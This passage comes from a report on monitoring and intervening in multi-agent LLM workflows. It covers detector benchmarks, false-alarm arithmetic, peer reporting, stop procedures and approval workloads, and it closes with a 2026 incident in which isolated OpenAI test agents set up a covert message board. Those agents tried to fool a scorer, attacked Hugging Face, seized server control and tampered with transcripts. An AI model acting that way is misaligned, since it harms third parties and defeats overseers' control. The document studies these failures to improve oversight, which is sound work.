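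BlindGuard, another successor to G-Safeguard, also learns without labelled attacks. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) tested it mainly on groups of four randomly linked agents. Its AUROC averaged 54% across five datasets, barely better than guessing, and ranged from 28% to 79%. On the worst dataset, it usually ranked normal behaviour as more suspicious than the real problem. The paper proposes that several operators train a shared detector without exchanging their raw records, since a detector trained in one field may not work in another.

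Success against attacks may also be weak evidence that a method can detect honest mistakes, such as a searcher relying on an outdated list of ASEAN members. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that evaluations of G-Safeguard and related methods concentrate on planted instructions, tampered tools and malicious agents.

### Twenty-five detectors on the same runs

*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detectors on agents solving escape rooms. The agents chose an order for the puzzles, read clues, solved mathematics or programming problems and used tools. Software generated the correct answer for every action, so nobody had to judge afterwards which actions were wrong. The agents ran on five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. About 20% of the 17,180 actions in the evaluation data were faulty.

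The last column of the table estimates how many faulty actions each detector would catch if it wrongly flagged 1% of normal ones, a figure Ma and colleagues did not measure. The estimate assumes that the scores of normal and faulty actions follow bell curves of equal width.

| Detector | Training examples | AUROC | Estimated share caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, a language model | None | 0.54–0.60 | 1–2% |
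| TAM, a graph detector | Normal actions only | 0.42 | Under 1% |
| DOMINANT, a graph detector | Normal actions only | 0.70 | 6% |
| G-Safeguard | 5% of faults labelled | 0.80 | 13% |
| G-Safeguard | All faults labelled | 0.83 | 16% |
| XGBoost, a set of decision trees | All faults labelled | 0.88 | 25% |

Labelled faults clearly helped, but they take a lot of work to collect from a workflow in use. The best detector, XGBoost, does not model the links between agents. It works from a table of features such as the length and meaning of each output. Following faults from agent to agent also added little accuracy for AgentSoV. However, all the agents in MAADBench follow the same basic workflow, so the links may have offered little to learn from. For the same reason, the test doesn't show how these detectors would perform on an unfamiliar topology.

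The first error in a sequence was generally harder to detect than the same kind of error on its own, while errors in the middle of a sequence were easier. An alarm is therefore likely to come after the fault has started to spread. Detectors were worst at catching errors in choosing which puzzle to solve next, with an average AUROC of 0.51. A bad choice can look reasonable until its consequences appear much later.

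An overseer also cannot rely on visible failures to reveal faulty actions. Depending on the model, 8% to 30% of faulty actions occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved. Language-model detectors caught these hidden faults about as well as obvious ones, but cost roughly a hundred times as much to run as conventional detectors. Their performance also varied widely with the model that had produced the actions, by almost 0.38 in AUROC when the detector was one version of Gemma 4.

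### False alarms over a whole run

A false-alarm rate of 1% per message sounds low, but a workflow may produce hundreds of messages. If a detector wrongly flags each normal message with probability $a$, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a clean run of $n$ messages is

$$1 - (1-a)^n$$

If a detector wrongly flags each harmless message with probability $a = 0.01$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n = 200$ such messages is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. To keep that chance at 5%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one message in 3,900.

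In practice, a detector's errors are rarely independent. If the 200 messages form 20 groups of ten similar messages, and the detector flags either all or none of each group, only 18% of clean runs trigger an alarm. The average is still two false alarms per run, but they come in groups of ten.

Using several thresholds at once also adds false alarms. SAIGuard sets its limits from clean runs, using the formula

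$$\tau = m + k \cdot 1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}$$

where $m$ is the median error and MAD is the median distance from it. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the errors follow a bell curve. With $k = 3$, a normal score would then exceed the limit about 0.13% of the time. But six agents and the workflow as a whole give seven scores per message. If these were independent, the false-alarm rate would be 0.9% per message, and 85% of clean runs of 200 messages would still raise an alarm. Reconstruction errors often have a long upper tail, which would make the rate higher.

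Raising the threshold leaves fewer false alarms to check but misses more faults. Suppose a company has 1,000 clean runs a day, each with 200 messages. A 1% false-alarm rate produces 2,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, they take 167 hours to check, which is a full day's work for about 21 people. At one false alarm per 3,900 messages, there are about 51 a day, which one person can check in a little over four hours. But under the same bell-curve assumption as before, even XGBoost would then catch only about 3% of faulty actions, down from 25%.

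An overseer could instead open a case only after several alarms in the same run. If each message has an independent 1% chance of raising a false alarm, about 5% of clean runs produce five or more. This rule is reasonable for faults that build up, such as a task that keeps circulating, but works poorly for a fault that consists of a single message, such as the wrong pair of capitals or one request to delete a database.

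Grouping related alarms saves reviewers work without raising the alarm threshold. If a detector flags the wrong pair at every step from the searcher's reply to the final response, a reviewer should get one case, with the earliest message at the top. Software can group alarms by trace identifier and by shared content. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter test in AgentSoV, checking whether one earlier fault would explain all the alarms. However, a reviewer who finds a harmless cause for the first alarm in a group may close the case without noticing that a later alarm has a different cause.

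Reviewers' workload affects the quality of review as well as its cost. Nguyen and colleagues describe how a workflow with five agents could turn one operation into five approval requests, and how an attacker could submit a dangerous action while reviewers are busy with many other requests. They also warn that when agents send requests to different reviewers, each reviewer may assume that another will catch any problem. These threats are hypothetical, drafted by a language model and reviewed by an expert. They are still worth testing for because a detector that produces hundreds of false alarms a day creates the conditions for them.

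### Agents that watch and report other agents

A developer can instruct the agents to report suspicious behaviour by their peers instead of adding an external monitor. This requires little extra reading because the agents already read one another's messages. In a decentralised design, it can also cover links that no external monitor watches, since the receiver of any message can report it if all agents report honestly. A peer may also know enough about the task to notice a problem that an outsider would miss. For example, the coder may see that the searcher's pair contradicts the coordinates it has just looked up.

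Agents don't reliably detect each other's faults without being asked. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests without a detector, agents running on DeepSeek-V3 answered general-knowledge questions while attackers fed them false information. The share of agents producing wrong or malicious output rose from 24% to 76% in three rounds. Shen and colleagues found that misleading a single agent could reduce a group's accuracy by up to 52 percentage points. Neither experiment asked the other agents to report anything, so peers with clear instructions might do better. The results do show that an agent can read a false message without recognising that it is false.

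Adding peer monitors helps less if they all run on the same model. Suppose three monitors each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault 0.8% of the time. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all copies of the model share, the group misses about 10% of faults, and adding a hundred more copies would hardly change this. A monitor that runs on a different model is therefore more useful than another copy, provided the two models don't share the same blind spot. Agents may also cooperate with the peers they are supposed to report.

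Using several monitors can also increase false alarms. If three peers each wrongly report 1% of messages, and any one report is enough for an alarm, the combined false-alarm rate is about 3%. Requiring two reports lowers this to 0.03% if the errors are independent. But with the 20% miss rate, the group would then miss 10.4% of faults instead of 0.8%, even if the peers' misses are independent. Requiring agreement also lets the majority block a correct report, much as peer criticism suppressed the correct minority view in the forecasting case.

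An agent may also report a peer in good faith and be wrong. The agents in Anthropic's program-conversion experiment mistook one another's work for deliberate obstruction. If they had been able to report their rivals, an overseer might have received three accusations of sabotage. Reports should therefore include the message or action that prompted them, so that someone can check the evidence in the logs.

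In a strict orchestrator design, a sub-agent can write only to the orchestrator, which could ignore a complaint or leave it out of its summary. A separate channel to the overseer avoids this and is essential if the complaint is about the orchestrator. The developer can test both the channel and the sub-agents by planting known faults among ordinary messages, then counting how many reports arrive and how many harmless messages the sub-agents report by mistake.

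## Intervening while the workflow runs

If the coder reports that the searcher's pair of capitals looks wrong, an overseer has to decide what to do while the agents keep working. The overseer can hold one message, which causes only a short delay, but the error may already be in another agent's context window. Stopping the whole workflow contains the error but also throws away work that was going well.

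### Eight interventions and their side effects

| Intervention | What it changes | What carries on | How it can harm the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a person for approval | One action waits for an answer | The other agents | The agent may wait for hours, or the person may refuse a necessary action |
| Holding or correcting a message | What the receiver reads | The sender and the receiver | The receiver may act without the information, or on a wrong correction |
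| Refusing a tool call | One action does not happen | The agent, which can try something else | The agent may give up or find a riskier method |
| Cutting a link | Two agents can no longer write to each other directly | Both agents and all other routes | Evidence may not reach the agent that needs it |
| Isolating an agent | The agent can neither send nor receive | The agent's own work | Others lose its knowledge or wait for a reply that never comes |
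| Returning to a saved state | The agents continue from an earlier point | Effects outside the workflow | Good work disappears, and some actions may happen twice |
| Withdrawing credentials | Outside systems refuse the agent access | Its reasoning, its messages and any work that needs no login | A job may stop halfway |
| Stopping everything | No agent takes another step | Jobs the agents started on other machines | All unfinished work stops, including the sound parts |

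The right intervention depends on how far the error has spread. Before the orchestrator forwards "Jakarta and Bangkok", the overseer only needs to correct the searcher's message. Once the coder has read those names, the overseer has to correct the coder as well. Isolating the searcher then would not fix the coder's mistake, and it would leave no agent to search again.

Refusing a tool call blocks one action but doesn't change the agent's goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. An agent refused permission to delete a folder might write a script that deletes it. A monitor therefore has to recognise the unwanted effect, whatever command produces it.

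Cutting links between agents can make matters worse, as happened when G-Safeguard was used against tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The experiment doesn't show why, but the detector may have flagged honest agents and so blocked their corrections.

Returning to a saved state works only for things that software can restore. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) presents AGDebugger, which saves every agent's state before each message. A developer can go back to any message, edit it and let the agents continue from there. For an agent that searches the web, the tool saves the page's address and the position on it, but not the programs running inside the page. It also cannot unsend an email. If the agents repeat the steps that led to the email, they may send it again, so the scaffolding should keep a separate list of actions not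 to repeat.

Withdrawing credentials, such as passwords and access keys, works even on an agent that ignores instructions, because the outside system rejects the agent's requests. However, some systems keep accepting requests from a session that the agent opened earlier. Withdrawing a key that several sub-agents share also cuts all of them off, which is a good reason to give each agent its own.

### How far a false claim spreads during a delay

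Suppose one agent in a decentralised design holds a false claim, and every agent that receives it passes it on to two new agents in the next step. After $t$ steps, the number of agents that hold the claim is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^t = 2^{t+1} - 1$$

This gives 3 agents after one step, 7 after two, 15 after three and 31 after four. If each step takes 30 seconds, a reviewer who takes two minutes to respond is four steps late.

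A relay that checks every message could have held back the first agent's two messages, and the claim would have stayed with that agent. The relay would have to catch both copies, because if one got through, 16 agents would have the claim after four steps.

By then, many interventions come too late. Fifteen of the 31 agents have already passed the claim on, so isolating any of them, including the one that started it, does not slow the spread. The messages to hold are the 32 that the 16 agents that received the claim last are about to write. A correction sent along the same routes at the same speed would stay four steps behind the claim. The overseer would have to write to all 31 agents directly, which requires a log of who received what.

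Real agents would spread the claim less regularly. Some would doubt it, and a group of 45 would run out of new recipients during the fifth step. If each recipient has a 50% chance of passing the claim on, about nine agents hold it after four steps. Telling agents to check a claim before they repeat it can therefore slow the spread even if some of them don't.

If an orchestrator with 30 sub-agents accepted the claim without checking it, the claim could spread even faster, reaching all of them in a single step.

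### Stopping each design

| Design | Where the stop order has to go | What can continue or restart the work |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with sub-agents | The orchestrator, then every sub-agent it has started | Sub-agents already at work, and any agents they created |
| Peers that write through a relay | The relay and every agent | Tool calls, and messages waiting in the relay |
| Peers that write directly | Every agent | Any agent the order misses, and messages in transit |
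| Shared board | The board and every agent | Open tasks and old messages that an agent reads later |

Stopping an orchestrator prevents new assignments, but a sub-agent that has already received its task can go on searching, running code or changing files, with no agent left to read its final report. If the overseer stops a sub-agent first, the orchestrator may treat the missing reply as an ordinary failure and create a replacement. It is safer to stop the orchestrator first and then stop the sub-agents on its list of running assignments.

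Peers may have no such list, and the overseer must reach all of them. If each stop order independently has a 99% chance of arriving, every agent stops about 85% of the time in a group of 16, but only about 37% of the time in a group of 100. If the scaffolding wakes an agent whenever a message arrives, one agent that misses the order can restart others by writing to them.

Tasks stay on a shared board after every agent has stopped, so an agent started later with the usual instructions may resume the work. Old claims can also keep agents from resuming a task they should finish. In Carlini's compiler team, an agent stopped halfway would have left its claim file behind, and the others would have avoided that task after a restart. The overseer should therefore block the board before stopping the agents, then clear old claims and messages before anyone resumes the work.

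Expiring credentials provide a backup when an agent misses a stop order. For example, each agent's access might expire after five minutes unless the overseer's software renews it. The overseer can then stop the group by ending the renewals, and an agent that missed the order loses its access within five minutes. But a fault in the renewal software would also stop a healthy workflow.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that a stop also withdraw every approval request still waiting for a person. Otherwise, someone who approves a request an hour later could set off the action the stop was meant to prevent. The scaffolding should also tell the model that nobody refused the request, so that the model does not mistake the stop for a decision about that action.

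### Restarting a conversation before it fails

In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) tested live restarts, a milder intervention than a full stop, in a game based on *Guess Who?*. One agent knows what the culprit looks like, and another knows what each of ten suspects looks like. They exchange questions and answers until the first agent accuses someone, which ends the game, so the monitor has to act before then.

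The monitor measures how unsure an agent is when it names a suspect. If the model gives suspect $i$ the probability $p_i$, one of the measures is the entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is zero when the model is certain and highest when it considers all suspects equally likely. A simple classifier, trained on 210 games, uses such measures and the number of turns so far to estimate the chance of winning. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the software erases the conversation and the agents start again.

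The results below are for Qwen-2.5-72B on 180 test games. The standard error of each success rate is just under two percentage points.

| Intervention | Games won | Average number of turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 23.9 |
| Restart the game, at most once per agent | 70.1% | 31.7 |
| Restart the game, at most twice per agent | 72.2% | 42.5 |
| Restart the game, using the worst monitor | 62.0% | 30.6 |
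| Repeat only the flagged agent's step | 56.6% | 20.1 |

One restart per agent also helped Llama-3.1-70B by 10.6 percentage points and GPT-4o by 6.1. A second restart added little for Qwen and made the games much longer. The poor result with the worst monitor suggests that the gain depends on restarting at the right moment, not just on playing twice.

Repeating only the flagged agent's step did not help and may have done harm, although the three-point difference could be chance. Repeating the step probably didn't help because the agent reread the same conversation, including whatever had confused it. This gives an overseer a reason to remove a false message from the record as well as reset the agent that reacted to it.

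Barbi and colleagues also reviewed 50 of the monitor's alarms from games that Llama played. In 48% of them, an agent had shared false information, and in 16% it kept asking about the same suspect. In another 12%, an agent had lost track of its role or forgotten something. The remaining 24% had no clear fault, so about a quarter of the restarts may have been unnecessary.

A second test involved irreversible actions. Agents shared a stock of fish that grew back only if they left enough of it. The intervention could not return the fish they had caught, so it restarted only their latest discussion. Groups running on Qwen-1.5-110B preserved the stock in 11 of 20 games with the intervention and 7 of 20 without it. The difference is encouraging, but with so few games it could be due to chance.

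Barbi and colleagues use "rogue" to describe agents that are confused. Their monitor could miss a searcher that is confidently wrong about Jakarta and Bangkok, and they did not build it to catch an agent that deliberately deceives others. It also needs the model's probabilities for its most likely next words, which some providers do not disclose.

### A trained editor that usually does nothing

Erasing a whole conversation is a drastic remedy for one bad message. Lin and colleagues, who developed the risk score for agents described earlier, also trained a small model to choose more limited repairs. This Editor looks at the workflow each time an agent finishes, before the next agent reads the output. It can choose one of six actions:

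- leave everything as it is
- have the current agent try again
- attach a warning to its output
- rerun an earlier agent and the steps that depended on it
- give guidance to the next agent
- insert an extra task, such as a check

It may intervene only once per run. To train it, Lin and colleagues completed each run both with and without the edit and rewarded the Editor according to the difference:

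$$r = \Delta c + 0.1\,\Delta I - C$$

Here $\Delta c$ is the change in the result. For a question with one right answer, it is 1 if the edit turns a wrong answer into a right one and $-1$ if it does the reverse. $\Delta I$ is the change in the average usefulness of the agents' outputs, and $C$ is the penalty for the edit, which ranges from 0.03 for a warning to 0.12 for rerunning an earlier agent. Leaving the run unedited scores zero.

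If we ignore $\Delta I$, a retry that repairs the answer scores 0.92, one that leaves its correctness unchanged scores −0.08, and one that ruins a correct answer scores −1.08. A retry is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of repairing the answer exceeds its chance of ruining it by more than eight percentage points.

In one example, the agents had to find out who helped a non-profit monorail company with its bond financing. The first agent identified the company but left out the financing. Without an intervention, the second agent wrongly named the Federal Transit Administration. When the Editor had the first agent try again, without supplying the answer, that agent mentioned the State of Nevada in its new report, and the later agents answered correctly.

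The Editor's workflows averaged 47.9 across six sets of tasks. AgentDropoutV2, which corrects or rejects unreliable messages, averaged 42.4, and AgentPrune, which removes links, averaged 38.9. DeepSeek-V4-Flash (33.5) and GPT-5.4-Mini (34.1), two general models that were instructed to do the same editing job but not trained for it, scored lowest. A capable model may therefore still be bad at deciding when to intervene.

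The main comparison leaves out the same workflows without intervention, so it is unclear whether the weaker methods did harm or just helped less. Lin and colleagues point out that the Editor beat their specially trained orchestrator, which averaged 44.6 on the same tasks without editing. But the Editor worked with a different, untrained orchestrator, so the gap doesn't measure what the edits contributed.

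### Replaying a failed run with a correction

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, tested corrections on runs that had already failed. Their method doesn't intervene live, but it provides evidence on whether changing one message can rescue a workflow. It has four steps:

1. A language model divides the log into attempts, each beginning with a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names a suspected mistake.
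3. It rewrites the orchestrator's plan or its instruction to a sub-agent.
4. The software restores the state just before the mistake and runs the workflow from there, three times.

The method accepts the suspected cause if at least two of the three replays succeed. It rejects the cause if the agents follow the new instruction but make almost no progress.

On Magentic-One, 17.6% of the edited replays succeeded on the harder tasks and 27.5% on an easier set. In another framework, 49% succeeded on mathematics problems. The main results don't include replays without an edit, so some of these successes may be due to luck. Two other methods asked for improvements only after the workflow had produced its final answer. They corrected none of 26 failures from one of the harder sets, which suggests that timing matters.

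Many edits had no clear effect. On one set of web tasks, average progress did not improve, and Ma, Zhang and colleagues suggest that some interventions may have hindered the agents. Two-thirds of the tests on these tasks were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the new instruction.

In one case, the web searcher received an edited instruction to jump to the bottom of a page, but it had no tool for this and scrolled down just one screen. After the researchers added such a tool and improved the handling of PDF files, three of the previously inconclusive cases could be solved. An overseer who corrects a message should therefore check that the receiver can carry out the corrected instruction.

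### People steering agents

People find this difficult too. Epperson and colleagues gave eight people with experience of language models a failed Magentic-One run, a list of errors that an earlier group had found, and 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer with AGDebugger. One of the two tasks closely resembled the capitals question. It asked which two birthplaces of US presidents are furthest apart from west to east.

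Only two of the eight participants succeeded. All eight together made 24 edits, 14 of which made an instruction more specific. Some participants asked the web searcher to visit three sites before replying, although it could handle only one action per instruction. Both successful participants had edited messages near the start of the run. Later edits often changed little, perhaps because the many earlier messages that conflicted with them had more influence on the models.

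Participants spent much of their time reading. In the earlier group, six people examined runs of 71 and 90 messages and took about ten minutes on average before they changed anything. A workflow that kept running would have moved far past the message they were reading in that time, so anyone who wants to correct a message usually has to pause the agents first.

*Magentic-UI* lets users intervene at any time by rewriting the next steps or taking over the agents' web browser. The system also asks users for help. Its designers found no objective way to determine the right moment to ask, but they wanted few interruptions, so it generally asks only after other agents have failed. Users who rely on these requests will therefore probably learn about problems late.

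### What an approver sees

A person who approves actions one at a time has much less to read, but may not see what matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request did not make the consequences clear; some involved both.

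An agent's explanation can make a dangerous command sound safe. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends showing the scaffolding's warning first, in its own row, and making hidden characters in the command visible. On a locked phone, people should be able to refuse a request but not approve it.

Some tools let users do more than approve or reject an action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), users of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can edit the details of an action before they approve it. Other tools ask for one decision on a whole plan. In Magentic-UI, users can rewrite the plan and must accept it before any agent starts. Reviewing the plan is a good way to catch a misunderstood question, but it would not prevent the error in the capitals example, because "Find the capitals, then compare the distances" is a sensible plan even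 if the searcher later returns the wrong pair.

### How many requests one person can judge

If an agent works for $w$ seconds between requests and a person takes $s$ seconds to judge each one, that person can serve at most

$$1 + \frac{w}{s}$$

agents without a queue. With two minutes of work between requests and 20 seconds per decision, the limit is seven agents, and even then the approver gets no break. With 20 agents, each one's turn comes round every 400 seconds, and it works for only 120 of them. The designers of Magentic-UI likewise regard people's ability to oversee many agents as the main limit on running tasks in parallel.

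It helps if agents ask for approval less often, provided they still ask before important actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which agents can read files and edit the user's project folders without asking. They need approval to submit a computing job or to write elsewhere in the user's home folder, because a change there could alter their own permissions. Such rules do not catch every excess. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the permitted folders but did more there than anyone had asked.

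*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that averaged 0.75 approval requests per task. With simulated approvers, the agents completed all 97 harmless tasks. At 0.75 requests per task, 1,000 tasks a day would produce 750 requests, which would take about four hours to decide at 20 seconds each.

The paper also simulated fatigue by making each request in a session raise the chance that the person approves the next one. The best policy depended on the assumed rate of fatigue. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* did describe becoming less careful and clicking through familiar requests, so a long series of approvals is weak evidence that the person trusts the agent.

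### When an automatic stop is preferable

A person is a poor safeguard when harm grows faster than they can respond, as with the false claim that reaches 31 agents in two minutes. Software should also refuse actions that are never acceptable, since a person has nothing to decide. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying fixed refusals first, then approving low-risk actions automatically and sending only the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them.

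For a doubtful case, let $p$ be the probability that an alarm is correct, $D$ the damage that would occur while a person decides, and $C$ the cost of an unnecessary stop. Stopping automatically is better on average when

$$p\,D > (1-p)\,C$$

If only 14% of alarms are correct, stopping at each alarm is worthwhile when the damage a correct stop prevents is more than about six times the harm a needless stop does. Deleting a customer database would easily meet this condition, but a doubtful web search probably would not.

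A temporary hold has a much smaller $C$ than a full stop. The software can hold a suspicious message or action immediately and let a person decide whether to release it, but someone still has to be available. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* found that four of the five harnesses it tested wait indefinitely for an answer. If the request comes from a sub-agent and the orchestrator is waiting for its report, one question left unanswered overnight can delay the whole task until morning.

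## The unplanned message board among OpenAI's test agents in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can break into software. Each agent had to attack one program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, closed environments without direct internet access, and OpenAI meant them to have no contact with one another. But they all fetched software packages from the same internal server, which did not keep its users apart, and about 1,200 agents found one another there.

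Two accounts of what followed appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and the changes it has made since. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI agreed with them on seven questions to investigate about the agents and limited the period they examined to 26 June–13 July. They did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it responded.

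### What people saw, and when

The table follows OpenAI's report, except that the date on which Hugging Face shut the agents out comes from Wijk and colleagues.

| Date | What people saw | What followed, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The work continued. OpenAI gives no reason |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that used the package server as a message board | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
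| 5 July | The server had failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July. It treated the problem as a software flaw |
| 8 July | No person, as far as OpenAI reports, saw the new main board | OpenAI lists no alert between the restart and 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, detected an intruder and shut it out on the 13th | OpenAI had not noticed the attack, so its tests continued |
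| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had lost any data | OpenAI had not connected the attack with its own agents |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity linked to the package server | Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of them | OpenAI blocked the test completely and went public the next day |

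The alert of 27 June is the most instructive because the responders correctly identified the message board but let the run continue. When the server failed a week later, the incident-response leaders did not know the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals, and it is still reviewing how its staff handled them.

The repair of 5 and 6 July removed a shared password, closed the vulnerable routes and replaced the server, which erased the old board. OpenAI's list of repairs includes no check for new messages. Erasing the board also did not change the agents' habits. The research model behind most of the later activity had been in training while the old board was in use, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the idea of using the server as a board more obvious to it.

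About a day after testing resumed, agents were leaving messages again, this time in folder names instead of files. Someone who searched only file contents would have missed them. OpenAI dates the first such entry to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while Wijk and colleagues put the start of the main board at about 23:00. The two times are probably compatible, because the agent that founded the board had been creating test folders for about seven hours before it wrote its first message.

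Ending the activity took longer than stopping the runs. Responders disabled 311 stores on the server that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had found material left by the earlier group and used it to regain control of the server. This is the risk described earlier for shared boards, that a new group of agents can continue the work of a stopped one.

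### What the agents wanted from the board

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks have no valid solution, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks it used. Those 198 were 22% of the tasks used but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In the first message on the main board, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help.

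Three hours after that message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours, the agents had worked out the correct flags without solving the tasks, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the paper that describes the test and expected an automated scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive this check, although OpenAI's version of the test did not include one, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell.

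The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. Agents targeted the company's systems because those might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The model classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records.

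On 11 July, one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. About 700 agents joined in all. Many of them wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

No agent alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it, and some of those wrote that reporting was not their job or that they had no way to do it. As far as either account shows, OpenAI had not set up a reporting channel, so the incident is weak evidence about how agents would behave if a developer told them to report their peers and gave them a way to do so.

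The agents sometimes restrained one another. One proposed emailing the owner of a private data set from a stolen account and asked the other agents on the message board to approve or veto the plan. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the plan. At the time, agents around them were breaking into other people's systems.

### A coordinator that nobody appointed

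About ten hours after the main board started, a second agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger remaining budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its projects. The newcomer split the work into several lines of research and assigned them to other agents, which often passed parts on to others. It also appointed recruiters, who persuaded agents near the end of their budgets to try experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing.

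Wijk and colleagues estimate that this coordinator sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with it. Because the sample was small, the true share of agents could plausibly be from about 17% to 48%.

Watching the coordinator would have revealed far more than watching an average agent. A monitor reading its record would have seen the main projects, the names of many participants and the reasons for the work. But the monitor would have missed about nine in ten assignments and would have struggled to follow the attack. The coordinator showed little interest in the search for Hugging Face credentials, which the founder had started, and other agents led the attack. By 11 July, the coordinator's share of assignments had fallen from about 20% to about 5% as others took over.

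An overseer also could not have chosen this agent in advance. It did not exist when the board began, and a diagram of the agents' connections would not have singled it out, because every agent on a shared board can reach every other. It differed from the others in its budget, the notes it inherited and what it wrote. An overseer would have had to read the board to learn which agent to watch, and by then would already have had reason to stop the test.

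Removing the coordinator might not have achieved much either. The closest thing to a test came at about 01:30 on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. By early that morning, all eleven agents that their analysis ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, but so many ordinary participants had also stopped that nobody can tell how much of the fall came from losing the coordinators. The attack had also failed to find anything useful about the scorer, which may have contributed to the fall.

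Checking a random sample of agents would have been a slow way to detect the board, which is a different problem from following everything on it. If 30,000 agents were running three hours after the first message, when 53 had posted, someone who read 100 records chosen at random would have had about a 16% chance of opening one of the 53. Starting with agents that had large budgets and tasks no model had solved would have been better, because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had harder tasks and more room to reason.

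The server was the best place to look for the unplanned messages. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of those that passed through the server in this period, which fits what Wijk and colleagues found. The agents had in effect created a single place where their messages could be read, as a relay or a known shared board would provide. Reading all 63,000 or so text messages would take one person about 350 hours at 20 seconds each, but a handful would have been enough to show that supposedly isolated agents were talking.

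### How complete the reconstruction is

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. For the first two, they worked with up to 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They then took a random sample of messages and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one, but most of those agents were missing. When OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, it found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

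OpenAI then provided a broader set of transcripts, chosen by a simple search for the board's location, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time, the team traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them and six more to a likely author. They conclude that the agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the board's messages. But many transcripts have gaps, partly because some sandboxes had reset, so the set contains only a little over 90% of what agents did on the board. The team also had to estimate the times of individual actions because the transcripts didn't record them exactly.

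Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked samples by hand. The agents used about $400,000 of computing credits. They once missed a large part of the data and once reported differences between two data sets that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

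GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, so it may share the blind spots of the agents it analysed. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have detected any.

The transcripts are not fully reliable, because some of the agents' attempts to tamper with their records succeeded. About 7% of the transcripts are false in places. All the alterations the team found were small tests and easy to spot. A careful alteration would be harder to find, so 7% is best read as a minimum. The team found no case in which an agent had changed an earlier part of its transcript.

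OpenAI's report seems to conflict with this, stating that none of the observed tampering affected the logs that OpenAI's graders or monitors ultimately see. The two teams may have been describing different logs or runs, but neither report explains the discrepancy. The discrepancy matters for oversight because a monitor that reads an altered record will judge actions that never took place.

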